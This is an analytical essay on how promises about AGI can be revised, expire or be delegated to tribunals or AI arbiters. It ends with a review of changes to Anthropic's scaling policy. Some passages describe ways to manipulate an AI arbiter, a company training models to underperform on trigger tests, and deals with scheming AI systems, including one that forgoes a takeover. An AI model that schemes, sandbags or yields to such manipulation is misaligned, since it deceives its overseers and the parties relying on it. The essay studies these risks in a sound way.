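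The result also depends on who is stronger when the talks begin. Newly independent countries reopened contracts that foreign companies had obtained on very favourable terms under colonial rule. Many would call that a just correction, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage could use the same clause to strip its rival of everything the rival had won. O'Keefe suggests imposing a heavy penalty on the stronger party if talks fail. That gives the weaker party a reason to make them fail, so it may be safer to keep the old terms in force until both sides accept new ones.

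### Moral learning, and promisers beyond a court's reach

None of the general rules releases a promiser just because they have come to a better moral view. A company that now thinks people in poor countries have a stronger claim than displaced workers can still pay the workers, and the payments still serve their purpose.

Moral learning can release parties from a promise once it has become law. A new statute that forbids a promised act may excuse a party to a contract. Article 64 of the Vienna Convention ends any treaty that conflicts with a new peremptory norm, a rule so basic that no treaty may override it, such as the ban on slavery. If the world's states came to accept such a norm against owning certain AI systems, a treaty dividing up ownership of those systems could become void. Hungary and Slovakia both accepted that no environmental rule had become a peremptory norm.

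This is a sensible guard against convenient changes in values, because a promiser must persuade many others before its new values can excuse it. But the process is slow, and a promiser powerful enough to shape the law could produce the excuse it wants.

All of these rules depend on a court that can hear the case. The International Court of Justice could rule on the Danube dams only because Hungary and Slovakia had signed an agreement asking it to. A state far ahead in AI could decline to sign such an agreement, and would then decide for itself whether changed circumstances excused it.

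## Sunset clauses and scheduled renewal

A sunset clause ends an obligation on a set date unless the parties renew it. This shifts the burden of winning agreement from those who want to end the promise to those who want to keep it. The promise can then lapse without anyone having to persuade a court that circumstances have changed.

Suppose an AI company promises a tenth of its profits to displaced workers. If the promise is permanent, the company needs the workers' consent to stop paying. If it expires after ten years, the payments continue only if the company agrees to renew it. The company doesn't have to give a reason for refusing, so it can drop the promise for being expensive just as easily as for being mistaken. In return, the workers get a promise that the company has less excuse to break during those ten years.

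Reviews and withdrawal rights also let parties reconsider, but under both of them the obligation continues if nobody acts.

| Term | If nobody acts | Who can end the obligation |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | It ends | Anyone whose consent the renewal needs |
| Mandatory review | It continues | The parties together, under their usual rules for changes |
| Right to withdraw | It continues | One party alone, for itself, usually after giving notice |

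### Jefferson's nineteen years

*Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (6 September 1789) makes the classic case for expiry. Jefferson argued that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that people may use it during their lives but may not burden those who come after. On this view, one generation can no more bind the next than one independent nation can bind another.

To turn this into a number, Jefferson first imagined a generation whose members all turn 21 on the same day and all die 34 years later. It could take on debts lasting 34 years on its first day of adulthood, 33 years a year later, and only one year at the age of 54. Real generations overlap, so he looked instead for when most of the adults who had agreed to something would be dead. He used a table by the French naturalist Buffon of the ages at which 23,994 people had died. In a society with that many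 births a year and the same pattern of deaths, 348,417 people would be over 21 at any time, and half of them would be dead within 18 years and 8 months. Jefferson rounded this up to 19 years and concluded that every debt, law and constitution should expire by then.

Jefferson expected the reply that a later generation could repeal a law it disliked. But legislatures represent people unequally, factions capture them and bribery corrupts them, so a law can survive long after most people have stopped wanting it.

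In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (4 February 1790), Madison replied that a constitution that kept expiring would lose the respect that comes with age, encourage factions and risk leaving the country with no government. He argued that some debts, such as the cost of repelling an invasion, benefit people not yet born, who can fairly help to pay them. His most practical objection was that most property rights depend on ordinary laws, so if those laws expired, property would lose value as the date approached, and people would fight over whether to restore the old rights or write new ones. He preferred to treat silence as consent, so that a law stays in force until people object to it.

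Madison's worry about property applies to a deal that divides resources between two states, because neither will invest much in its share if it may lose it in a few years. But his remedy assumes that people who object can act on their objections, and after a large shift in power they may not be able to.

### How long treaties last

Koremenos, in *The Continent of International Law* (2016), studied a random sample of treaties and found that the typical one has a finite duration. More than 80% of economic agreements have an end date, compared with just over half of environmental ones. The average agreement also lets members withdraw but has no escape clause.

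In *Flexibility provisions in the design of international law*, part of the same book, Koremenos argues that a finite term can make a commitment more credible, which would make these figures less surprising. States often break agreements because events turn out differently from what they expected, and they have less need to break an agreement that will soon end or be renegotiated.

Her formal model, in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, concerns states that don't know how an agreement will divide its gains between them but learn this from experience. The more uncertain they are, the more they prefer a short term followed by renegotiation. "Noise", or variation in results, weakens this preference. If one side does badly for a few years, noise makes it hard to tell whether the terms are unfair or the side was unlucky, so the states gain less from reopening them. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting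 around International Uncertainty*, adds that states choose finite terms more often when they are more averse to risk and less often when such terms are burdensome.

Haftel and Thompson (2018) similarly argue in *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?* that states renegotiate investment treaties when they learn more about the treaties' legal and political consequences.

All this favours short terms for promises about AGI, since uncertainty is high and the parties have a lot to lose. But a state may also want a short term because it expects to be stronger when the term ends. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a state expecting to gain power gives something up when it agrees to terms that make exit harder. Insisting on a short term may therefore be a sign that a state expects to grow stronger.

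### Two treaties with a date in them

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Its members agreed to meet after 25 years and decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. *Networked Nonproliferation* explains that states hesitate to bind themselves indefinitely at the start of such an agreement because they have little idea who will benefit from it later. The treaty also provides for reviews every five years and lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests.

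In 1995 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely. By then they had 25 years of evidence about which countries had sought nuclear weapons, so the first term had served as a trial period. But the countries without nuclear weapons also gave up their best means of putting pressure on the countries that had them, which was the threat to withhold renewal. In exchange they got a set of disarmament principles and a stronger review process. Dissatisfied members can still complain at the reviews, but those in 2005, 2015 and 2022 all ended without an agreed final document, and the treaty stayed in force each time.

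The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 has no expiry date. It set aside disputes over territory and let its main members call a review conference after it had been in force for 30 years. Forethought suggests that this provision may have made the treaty possible, because the signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. The 30 years ended in 1991, but nobody called the conference for decades afterwards. The members had dealt with minerals, the most valuable resource, in a separate 1991 protocol that bans mining. Even if it isn't used, a right to reopen a treaty can help by making signing less frightening. It worked in Antarctica partly because no country came close to being able to take the whole continent.

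### Temporary laws and American surveillance

Legislatures also use end dates to learn. The legal scholar Jacob Gersen argued in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that expiring laws suit newly recognised risks, because legislators can act before they know much and review the law later. American surveillance law is a good test of whether they do review it.

In 2013 journalists revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk under a law with an end date. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Origins and Impact of the FISA Provisions*, Congress let the expiring powers lapse for one day, then extended them to March 2020 with new limits. They expired in 2020. But *Government FISA Authorities Sunset With No Clear Path For Reauthorization* (2020) notes that when people have demanded reform, Congress has typically kept existing powers in place,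 often through short extensions, until it could agree on changes.

Another power, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, lets agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without a separate court order for each target. The agencies also collect messages that Americans send to those foreigners. Congress gave the power an end date in 2008 and a new one at every renewal. It has made most of its changes to the law at these renewals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). The 2024 deadline produced a real review, which both limited and expanded the power. Congress tightened oversight of FBI searches involving politicians and journalists, and banned the collection of messages that merely mention a target. But it also required more kinds of companies to help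 and allowed surveillance of drug trafficking.

The FBI made 119,383 searches for Americans' data in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). It is hard to say how much the 2024 renewal contributed to the drop, because it wrote the FBI's own approval procedures into law.

The next deadline was 20 April 2026. Michigan Public (2026) reported that five-year and 18-month renewals both failed, after which Congress extended the law to 30 April. It then added another 45 days, part of what CyberScoop's *Congress kicks the can down the road on surveillance law (again)* (2026) calls a "perennial ritual". Democrats turned against a further extension after President Trump chose Bill Pulte to oversee the intelligence agencies, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026). Section 702 lapsed on 12 June, for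 the first time since it became law. The immediate cause was a dispute over an appointment, and Congress had still not settled whether agencies should need a warrant to search for Americans' data.

The lapse stopped very little, because existing orders stay in force until they expire (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, 2026). A court had reportedly approved another year of surveillance in March, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027. In November, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reported that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted a renewal before the end of the year. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) described a plan to attach it to the annual defence bill, although the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform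 the law. By mid-November Congress had not decided. Whoever schedules a renewal vote can hold it while the legislators most likely to approve it are in office.

Section 702 gives a government extra power, so the government has to justify keeping it when the end date arrives. But if a state promises for ten years not to use AI to coerce its neighbours, the neighbours will have to persuade it to renew that restraint. The end of a restraint can be welcome, as when the US Constitution's bar on outlawing the slave trade expired in 1808. In general, though, sunset clauses are safer on emergency powers to use AI than on promises not to abuse it.

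### Racing before the deadline

End dates pose a further problem when the promise concerns AGI, because the parties may be far less equal when it expires than when they made it. Forethought points out that the new terms will reflect this inequality, so much of the benefit of a longer deal would be lost.

The other problem starts before the deadline. Suppose two states have a pact of restraint with two years left, after which they will bargain over 100 units of new resources. If they are equally strong, each will get 50. In either year, a state can race to improve its AI. It loses 10 units by racing but shifts 20 from its rival's share to its own. If both race in the same year, the shifts cancel out and each loses 10. The only penalty for racing is that the rival may race too.

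| What the states do | State A's result | State B's result |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 50 | 50 |
| Only A races, in the last year | 60 | 30 |
| Both race in the last year | 40 | 40 |
| Both race in both years | 30 | 30 |

Game theorists solve this by backward induction, starting with the last year. In that year, racing costs 10 and brings in 20 whatever the rival does, so both states race. In the first year, a state might hold back if that would persuade its rival to hold back in the second. But it knows the rival will race in the second year anyway, so both race from the start and end up with 30 each when they could have had 50. By the same reasoning, both would race from the start even if the pact had twenty years to run.

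Restraint can survive if nobody knows when the pact will end. Suppose that each year the pact has a better than even chance of lasting another year. The first state to race gains 10, but its rival then races every year too, and each loses 10 a year from then on. Both states expect the pact to last more than one further year, so racing first would, on average, lose a state more than it gains.

Real states won't calculate as neatly as this. In experiments with similar games, people often cooperate until close to the end. Cooperation seems more likely to unravel partially than completely, though with AI the last two or three years could be enough to settle who wins.

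An approaching negotiation can also discourage progress. In climate talks, countries may ask a member that has built up clean technology to cut its emissions further, so a short agreement gives each member a reason to invest less. Similarly, a state may put off building good tools for sharing AI safely if it expects its partners to demand more of it once it has them. The effect depends on whether a party expects a stronger position to bring it better terms or greater demands.

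### Dates and events

Drafters who set a fixed date also assume that they know roughly how fast the world will change. Jefferson based his 19 years on how quickly people die. A promise about AGI is more likely to become outdated because of new knowledge than because the people who made it have died, and in a fast transition 19 years could be far too long.

A promise that ends too early can be as bad as one that ends too late. Suppose a company makes a ten-year promise about its conduct after AGI. If AGI arrives in the second year, the company may have to follow outdated terms for eight years. If AGI arrives in the twelfth, the promise will have expired before it required anything.

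The drafters could tie expiry to a measured event instead of a fixed date. For example, the promise could end two years after AI data centres first use a tenth of the world's electricity. This follows the pace of change better, and because the timing is uncertain, it also weakens the backward reasoning that leads to a race. But the incentive to race returns as both sides see the event approaching.

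Parties can also manipulate the events that start or end an obligation. If reaching a test score would end a company's obligation, the company can train its models specifically for that test. If the score would start an obligation, the company can hold back its best model or train it to do badly. If the trigger is a profit threshold, the company can move profits between subsidiaries or from one year to another. Even a physical measure like electricity use depends on who reports it and what counts as an AI data centre. Worldwide totals are safer triggers than anything that happens inside a company, because a single company will have difficulty changing them.

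Drafters can limit the damage by combining the two methods, for example by ending the promise after the electricity threshold, but no earlier than ten years and no later than thirty years after signing. Manipulation could then change the date only within that range. A promise that matters only after AGI also needs a minimum period that starts when AGI arrives, so drafters again face the difficulty of defining AGI. Microsoft and OpenAI avoided that difficulty by fixing dates of 2030 and 2032 for several of their terms, but those dates will pass whether or not AI has become powerful by then.

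### Staged renegotiation

Forethought proposes that two great powers could divide future resources in stages. The first agreement would cover only resources likely to be useful within about 20 years, and the parties would commit to negotiating the rest near the end of that period. This limits the harm if leaders sign something unwise, perhaps because they don't yet understand or trust the advice they get from AI. Forethought acknowledges that the stronger side might dictate the next stage and that the parties might race before it begins.

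Even a small first stage can provide some insurance. In Forethought's example of the United States and China, which measures utility by the logarithm of resources, racing for 10,000 units at even odds is worth 100 units to each state. Suppose the first stage divides only 100 of the 10,000 units, giving each state 50 permanently. The winner of the race takes the rest and ends up with 9,950, while the loser keeps 50. Before the race, this arrangement is worth about 705 units to each state. That is seven times as much as with no deal, but far less than the 5,000 each would get from a full even split.

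This works only if the loser keeps its 50 units after the first stage ends. If the winner can take them back, the deal is worth no more than the original gamble. The agreement should therefore apply expiry only to new resources, much as existing surveillance orders continued after Section 702 lapsed.

The stages may also be impossible to separate. The resources that matter in the first 20 years include chips, power stations and robot factories, and whoever has the most of those will probably get most of what comes later. Twenty years may be far too long if AI speeds up research. Several short stages would allow more correction but also create more deadlines to race towards.

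The parties could reduce the incentive to race by agreeing on a better default, under which the old shares also apply to new resources if they fail to negotiate new terms. In the two-year example, an even split would then continue no matter who was ahead, so a state that raced would spend 10 and gain nothing. However, this default makes the first agreement much harder to correct, because whichever side benefits from a mistake can keep it in place by refusing to negotiate.

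The parties could apply the default to only part of the new resources and bargain over the rest. In the same example, racing for a year shifts 20 units when all 100 are open to bargaining. If the default covers a tenth of them, racing shifts 18 units and uses up 10, so both states will race. The default has to cover at least half before racing gains no more than it uses up. Guaranteeing a tenth of future resources is therefore a small commitment that protects the loser, but preventing a race takes a much larger one, which the leader must be unable to ignore when the first stage ends.

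## Promising a procedure instead of an outcome

Staged renegotiation favours whoever is stronger when the talks begin. The parties could instead agree now on who will settle the open questions later, and how, and bind themselves to accept the result. O'Keefe calls this "constrained temporal decision transmission". It leaves the decision to someone who will know more, but the parties have to constrain that decision, because a court won't enforce an agreement unless it can work out what each side owes.

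A 1981 New York case that O'Keefe cites shows how little a promise may need to specify to be binding. A delicatessen's lease let it renew at a rent that it and the landlord would agree on later. The court refused to enforce this, since American law doesn't treat an agreement to agree as binding. But it added that the renewal would have been valid if the lease had contained a method for working out the rent, or had tied the rent to some outside event or standard. A state that promises to "agree on a fair division of resources after AGI" has promised no more than that landlord did. If it promises to accept a particular tribunal's division, its rival can at least cite the tribunal's ruling.

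### What the parties must settle in advance

Suppose an AI company has promised displaced workers a tenth of what it gains from AI, but profit no longer measures those gains. A promise to set the amount by a procedure needs six parts.

| Part | Possible term | Risk if the drafters leave it out |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How much did the company gain from AI last year, in dollars? | The decider reopens whether workers deserve a tenth at all |
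| Decider | One member chosen by each side, and a chair chosen by an outside body | The parties argue about who decides |
| Evidence | The company's accounts and computing records, open to both sides | The company discloses only what helps it |
| Standard | The closest estimate, including computing power the company keeps for itself | The decider applies a private idea of fairness |
| Deadline | Six months after the end of the year | The company stalls |
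| Default | Last year's payment | Whoever gains from having no decision prevents one |

The default needs the most thought because it determines who gains from delay. Suppose an accurate ruling would cost the company $10 billion, and the company can prevent a ruling by withholding its records. If the default payment is zero, the company saves $10 billion by withholding them. If the default is last year's payment of $8 billion, it saves only $2 billion. If the default is $12 billion, the company would want a ruling, but the workers would gain by obstructing one. The drafters could set a high default for when the company is at fault and a low one for when the workers are, but someone would then have to decide who was at fault.

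O'Keefe notes that naming a particular person as the decider is risky in a long agreement, because that person may die, retire or acquire a conflict of interest. Naming a body that will appoint someone when a dispute arises is safer. A promise about AGI should probably name a second body as well, in case the first has closed or come under one side's control.

### Experts, boards and tribunals

| Decider | How binding | Expertise | How the loser can contest the result |
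|---|---|---|---|
| Expert determination | Binding, but needs a court or tribunal to enforce it | A specialist in the disputed subject | On narrow grounds, such as fraud or bias |
| Dispute board | Anything from advice to a final ruling | Usually three specialists who know the project | Often in arbitration or court |
| Arbitration | Binding and directly enforceable | Whatever the parties ask for | Very little |
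| Court redirecting a charity | Binding on the trustees | Legal, with an official to compare plans | By objecting before the final order |
| Long reflection | Only as binding as people's restraint | Potentially everyone's | At any time |
| AI model | As binding as the contract makes it | Potentially very broad, but hard to verify | However the parties provide |

Expert determination works best for technical questions, such as what a company is worth. The panel that was to verify AGI for Microsoft and OpenAI is an example. Expert determination is usually quicker and cheaper than arbitration, but no treaty helps a party enforce an expert's decision abroad. British courts will overturn a decision for fraud, bias, a serious departure from the expert's instructions or a failure to give reasons. An honest mistake usually stands unless the contract lets a court correct "manifest error". That may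 be tolerable for one year's payment, but it makes expert determination a poor way to decide permanently what a promise means.

Dispute boards are common in large construction projects. The parties choose the members at the start, so the board already knows the work when a dispute begins. They can also agree to comply with the board's rulings while either side challenges them elsewhere. This seems especially useful for promises about AGI, because the stronger side gains little by dragging out the case and a later tribunal can still correct a mistake. But a board costs money even in years without disputes, and it may just split the difference. A company that expects this has a reason to open with an extreme claim.

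In arbitration, the parties write their own rules and choose what the tribunal may decide. A 1958 treaty, the New York Convention, provides for enforcing arbitration awards across borders. Arbitration works less well when a dispute involves many parties or when later cases need a precedent to follow. Critics also consider it unfair to employees and consumers, and displaced workers facing an AI company would be in a similar position. An agreement can use several methods in turn, starting with talks and ending with arbitration.

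### When a charity outlives its purpose

All of these methods need parties who can argue their side. A promise to the public or to future generations is more like a charitable trust whose founder has died. If such a trust can no longer do what its founder asked, courts in England and many American states can use the doctrine of cy-près to redirect the money to the nearest workable purpose.

Francis Jackson, a Boston opponent of slavery, died in 1861. He left $10,000 to trustees to create "a public sentiment that will put an end to negro slavery", and $2,000 to help people who had escaped from it. Some of his heirs challenged the will. While the judges were considering the case, the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery. The heirs then argued that Jackson had wanted to free the slaves, not to feed or educate them, so his purpose had been achieved.

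In *Edmund Jackson vs. Wendell Phillips & others* (1867), the Massachusetts court disagreed. It held that Jackson's immediate purpose was the moral education of the public, that his ultimate purpose was to improve the lives of Black Americans, and that neither had been fully achieved. It sent the case to a master, a court official, to compare plans for the money. Four of the seven trustees wanted to give part of the $10,000 fund to an anti-slavery newspaper with a circulation of no more than 3,000. The others wanted to spend it all on a society that ran schools for freed people. The master chose the schools because he thought educating freed people came closest to freeing them, and the court agreed.

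How far a court can adapt a gift depends on the founder's wording. The judges relied on the case of Lady Mico, who in 1670 left £1,000 "to redeem poor slaves" without specifying where. After Britain abolished slavery in its colonies, an English court used the fund, which had grown a hundredfold, to educate the freed slaves. Betton had limited a similar gift to slaves in Turkey or Barbary, so the English courts refused to use it for the freed slaves and gave it to charity schools in England and Wales. By the same logic, a promise to help "people whom AI has harmed" would be easier to adapt than a promise to retrain laid-off programmers.

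Jackson's trustees didn't carry out the court's plan. Four of them, including Wendell Phillips, whom Jackson had chosen as president, wanted to give the schools no more than $5,000 and spend the rest on winning Black Americans the vote, which they believed Jackson would have preferred. In *Attorney General v. Garrison* (1869), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court replied that a political campaign isn't a charity and removed all four. The court had already struck down Jackson's gift to the campaign for women's rights because that campaign aimed to change the law. Phillips and his colleagues may well have understood Jackson better than the judges did, but the judges had to apply the legal definition of charity, which Jackson had no part in writing.

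### The long reflection

MacAskill (2026), in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, notes that almost nobody has described a good future after superintelligence, which makes one hard to promise. He and the philosopher Toby Ord had earlier proposed that humanity promise a process instead. As the EA Forum's *Long reflection* describes it, humanity would first reduce the risk of its own destruction to an acceptable level. It would then spend centuries, or perhaps as long as a million years, working out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible with the universe's resources.

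This proposal leaves open almost everything that an arbitration clause would specify, including who takes part, what standard they apply and when they finish. It mainly requires that nobody take an irreversible step until the reflection ends. According to the EA Forum entry, critics reply that making humanity safe enough to start would itself take irreversible decisions about global government, space settlement and the enhancement of human minds, the same decisions that the reflection was supposed to inform. Someone would also have to enforce the moratorium, and whoever had that much power could probably control the debate too.

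MacAskill has also suggested a more gradual version, described in *Why viatopia is important*. Delegates to a global constitutional convention would extend it whenever they found more questions they needed to consider, so nobody would have to guess in advance how long it should last. But every extension prolongs the interim arrangements, so anyone who benefits from them has a reason to keep finding questions.

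### An AI model as arbiter

Ava and Ben, who bet on whether a better world is simply one with more total wellbeing, need a ruling within their lifetimes. Forethought suggests they choose a developer they both roughly trust and agree on a date and the exact wording of a question. On that date they put the question to one of the developer's models, which may not exist yet when they sign. The model must first pass agreed tests of fairness, openness and rigour. It then reviews what people have learned, reasons about the question itself, and either names a winner or cancels the bet. Forethought argues that a model has no personal ties to either side, that its biases may be easier to audit than a person's, and that it could have a record of answering many similar questions fairly.

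Choosing a model is harder when large interests are at stake. If the parties name a model that exists today, they can inspect it thoroughly, but it won't know what people learn later. If they name a developer, that developer may turn out to be one of the parties or depend on one. For example, an AI company that owes money to displaced workers might well have built the best model available. An outside body could instead pick from models that neither side built or controls, even if those models are somewhat less capable.

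The wording of the question can also decide the result. Suppose the model gives Ava's moral view a 40% chance of being correct and two rival views 30% each. She loses if the question is whether her view is probably correct, but wins if the question is which view is most likely to be correct.

Nobody has yet tried using AI models to judge disputes of this size, so there is no direct evidence of how they would judge them. Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that language models comparing two answers often favoured whichever came first and tended to prefer longer ones. Today's models are far more capable, but it is still worth putting a case to an AI arbiter in both orders, with the parties' names swapped, and treating inconsistent verdicts as no decision.

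More recently, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested how much consideration five models showed for other AI systems in seven settings. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more consideration for their own model families than for others. The study didn't test whether models favour the companies that built them, but its findings are a reason not to let a model rule on claims by models from its own family.

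Deliberate manipulation is probably a bigger danger. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that people control most of what an AI system sees and remembers. Even if a model can check facts on the internet, a determined attacker could pause it after each search and forge the requested page. People can also try many slightly different phrasings, or alter the model's internal activity, until it agrees to something. A party with its own copy of the arbiter could privately test thousands of arguments and submit only the most effective, which nobody can do with a human judge. To prevent this, the outside body could choose the model after both sides have submitted their arguments, and a third party could run it on computers that neither side controls.

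Using several models would help if they made different mistakes. If three models each err 10% of the time, independently, a majority of them will err only 2.8% of the time. But models trained on much the same text will often err together, so the real improvement would be smaller. Nobody has an answer key for moral questions, so the error rate on them can't be measured.

### Voiding bad deals and capping stakes

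An arbiter could also decide whether a deal should have been made. Existing law seldom releases people from a deal just because they judged poorly. Forethought proposes that parties agree to cancel a deal if a future AI model finds that it was badly conceived, given what they could have known when they signed. The law could require such a clause, especially in deals over future income.

The arbiter would have to distinguish a mistake made at signing from regret at losing. One useful check is whether the complaint would still make sense if the person complaining had won. Ben can't complain that the moral view he bet against turned out to be correct, because he accepted that risk. But if he never understood that losing would leave him with nothing to live on, his reasoning when he signed was flawed, whether he won or lost.

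Hindsight makes this harder, because a reviewer who knows who lost tends to find the warning signs obvious. Holding the review before anyone knows the result, or at least hiding the result from the reviewer, would help. The review should also cover every deal automatically. If only losers ask for one, and the reviewer wrongly cancels a tenth of sound deals, winners will collect only nine-tenths of what they were due.

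Forethought also considers allowing such deals only for people who can show that they understand them. It expects disagreement over how much understanding to require, as there is over consent to euthanasia. Under its proposed cap, nobody could stake more than 10% of their eventual share, and no one would have to judge how wise anyone is. An alternative is to limit how much of the future's resources any one person may own.

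A cap on trading greatly reduces the gains when there are only two parties. Ava and Ben's original deal, in which he staked all 50 of his units, raises the good she expects to do from 545 to about 1,040. With a 10% cap, Ben can stake only 5 units, and the good she expects to do rises only to a little under 600. If she makes the same small deal at fair odds with nine people like Ben, it rises to about 990, and none of them risks more than a tenth of what they have. Two great powers can't spread their stakes like this, so a cap would protect them from a bad deal mainly by making the deal smaller.

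### Promises to AI systems

Some researchers want to promise AI systems something in return for help, such as revealing that their goals differ from their developer's, but nobody knows what would count as a reward. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems*, written for an imaginary company, says it isn't clear what AI systems want or whether the idea of wanting applies to them. It is also unclear whether the promise would be made to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), a single running copy, or a larger system made of many copies.

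The draft therefore leaves the content of the promise to be decided later. The company says it intends to compensate AI systems for harm they suffer by helping, if it can do so without significant harm to its other interests, but it can't make a firm commitment yet. It commits more definitely to keeping the evidence. It will save the weights of every model it deploys, unless the model asks it not to, along with the prompts from experiments in which it deceived a model. People who understand AI systems better could then work out what the company owes and to whom. The company still decides how much harm to its own interests is too much, so it could easily avoid compensating them.

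Lukas Finnveden of Redwood Research proposes a standard for that later decision: an AI system shouldn't regret having helped. The payment would depend on how much the system lost and how much people gained, and would never exceed what people gained. Some debts would be too large to pay. For example, if a system gave up an 80% chance of taking over the world, no company could give it 80% of all future resources.

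Finnveden leaves open whether to measure harm and benefit by what actually happened or by what the system could have expected, but argues that expectations must matter to some extent. Suppose a system's confession has a one in a thousand chance of preventing a disaster. If people pay only when it does, the payment must be a thousand times as large to offer the same reward on average, so it is easier to pay a little for every such confession. The regret that the promise is meant to prevent therefore depends partly on whether helping was a reasonable choice at the time, much as with Ben's bet.

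One experiment shows how uncertain it is what a promise should offer. Researchers at Redwood Research and Anthropic gave Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks it didn't want to do, and in some cases also offered it up to $4,000 for causes of its choice, according to Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*. The model took the deals it was offered more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated the money. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than offering to let it take its objection to the person responsible for model welfare at Anthropic.

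Suleyman (2026) objects in *A warning about 'model welfare'* that AI systems have no feelings or preferences, so there is nothing to compensate. A procedural promise can allow for this, since the later process may find that the company owes nothing. His other objection is harder to answer. He argues that a system trained to believe it may have rights will be harder to control, and a promise could encourage that belief whatever the later process finds.

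The promise also has to persuade an AI system that has good reason to doubt it. As Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* notes, a system that isn't sure of being paid needs a more generous offer. If it thinks there is a one in four chance that people will pay, it may want four times as much. Leaving the content of the promise open gives the system another reason for doubt. The conditions in *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* add to that doubt, because people would pay only after verifying that the system had complied and would spend the money acceptably. Unless someone independent makes those checks, the people who owe the payment will decide whether they owe it.

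### Changing the procedure

No procedure is neutral, because someone has to choose who may speak and what counts as evidence, and those choices favour some results over others. The Massachusetts judges had a rule against political charities, and an AI arbiter will have whatever values its training produced. Still, people who disagree about an outcome can sometimes accept the same procedure, as Ava and Ben do. They can also limit the effect of the arbiter's values by asking it a narrow question and settling the other terms of the bargain themselves.

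Capture is a more serious problem. The promiser often pays for the procedure and supplies most of the evidence. If it can also choose or intimidate the decider, it can escape its obligations while appearing to keep its word, whereas an open breach would at least alert everyone else. The parties can make capture harder by splitting appointments, funding the decider in advance and requiring it to publish its reasons, though none of this would stop a state with a decisive strategic advantage.

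Better knowledge may also discredit the procedure. Researchers might find that developers can secretly steer the kind of model the parties chose as arbiter. Or people might conclude that AI systems have interests, and that a tribunal that never hears from them is unjust. The parties can prepare for this by including a procedure for amending the original one, as constitutions do. But the amendment procedure may turn out to be flawed too, and so may any procedure added to correct it.

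This regress matters less for honest mistakes than it seems to. Suppose each level has an independent 10% chance of being badly designed, and a sound level can repair those below it. With three levels, the chance that all are flawed is one in a thousand. But extra levels make capture more likely. If the stronger side has an independent 10% chance of capturing each level, it has about a 27% chance of capturing at least one of three, and from the top level it can rewrite everything below.

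The parties can reduce that danger by limiting what the upper levels may do. They could let those levels change how the decider hears future disputes, but not reopen old rulings or cancel payments already due. The regress then has to stop at either a rule that nobody can change or a requirement that all the parties consent. If they can't agree on a change, the old procedure continues, and if nobody trusts it any longer, only the default is left. They should therefore choose a default that both sides could accept for a very long time.

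## Promises that a company can rewrite on its own

An amendment rule protects a promise only if the promiser needs someone else's agreement to change it. Many of AI companies' public promises lack this protection. The company writes the promise, posts it on its website and can replace it on its own, and the only thing it loses by doing so is trust.

A company usually loses less trust by rewriting a promise than by breaking it. Suppose a company has promised to stop training any model it can't secure, and stopping would cost it $3 billion. If openly breaking the promise would lose it trust worth $4 billion, it will keep its word. But if it can amend the promise a month before it has to stop, and lose trust worth only $1 billion, it will do that instead.

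Anthropic and OpenAI have both changed prominent promises on their own. Those promises mostly concern conduct before AGI, so the changes are indirect evidence about what companies will do afterwards. These cases were also a fairly mild test of whether companies keep their promises, because both companies still needed employees, customers and investors, whereas a company with a decisive strategic advantage might need none of them.

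### Anthropic's if-then promises

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which consisted mainly of if-then promises. If a model could do certain dangerous things, such as help someone make a biological weapon, the company would adopt a stricter set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level. If the safeguards weren't ready, it would pause. As late as May 2025, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called this "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless adequate protections were in place.

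Anthropic defined levels 2 and 3 in detail but deliberately left level 4 and above mostly blank. It later explained that it couldn't yet specify safeguards for models several generations away, and that it had hoped governments would see the danger and help by the time it built such models (Anthropic, 2026). In effect, the company had promised to decide its obligations later, and no one else had a say in that decision.

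Several early revisions made the policy easier to comply with. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the deadline to six months. It reasoned that rushing makes tests worse, which is plausible, and the three-day delay did little harm. But Anthropic itself changed the deadline it had missed. In March 2025 it also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below.

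In May 2025, the company narrowed the security requirements of level 3 so that they no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders, and it began applying level 3 to its models the same month. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the dangers at this level mostly didn't depend on theft. Other revisions added capability thresholds, so not every change weakened the company's commitments.

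### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy and dropped the promise to pause. It now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It kept its existing safeguards but moved some stronger ones, such as security against hackers working for powerful states, into the industry recommendations.

The company added three things in return. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals that the company will grade itself on but doesn't treat as binding. Risk reports, due every three to six months, explain how dangerous its models are and why it is going ahead with them. In some circumstances, outside experts must review those reports.

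Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still includes a promise to delay under either of two conditions, and Anthropic decides whether either applies. If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, the company will hold back its own until it can make a strong case for safety. It will also delay if all its rivals at that level have strong safeguards and its own are weaker.

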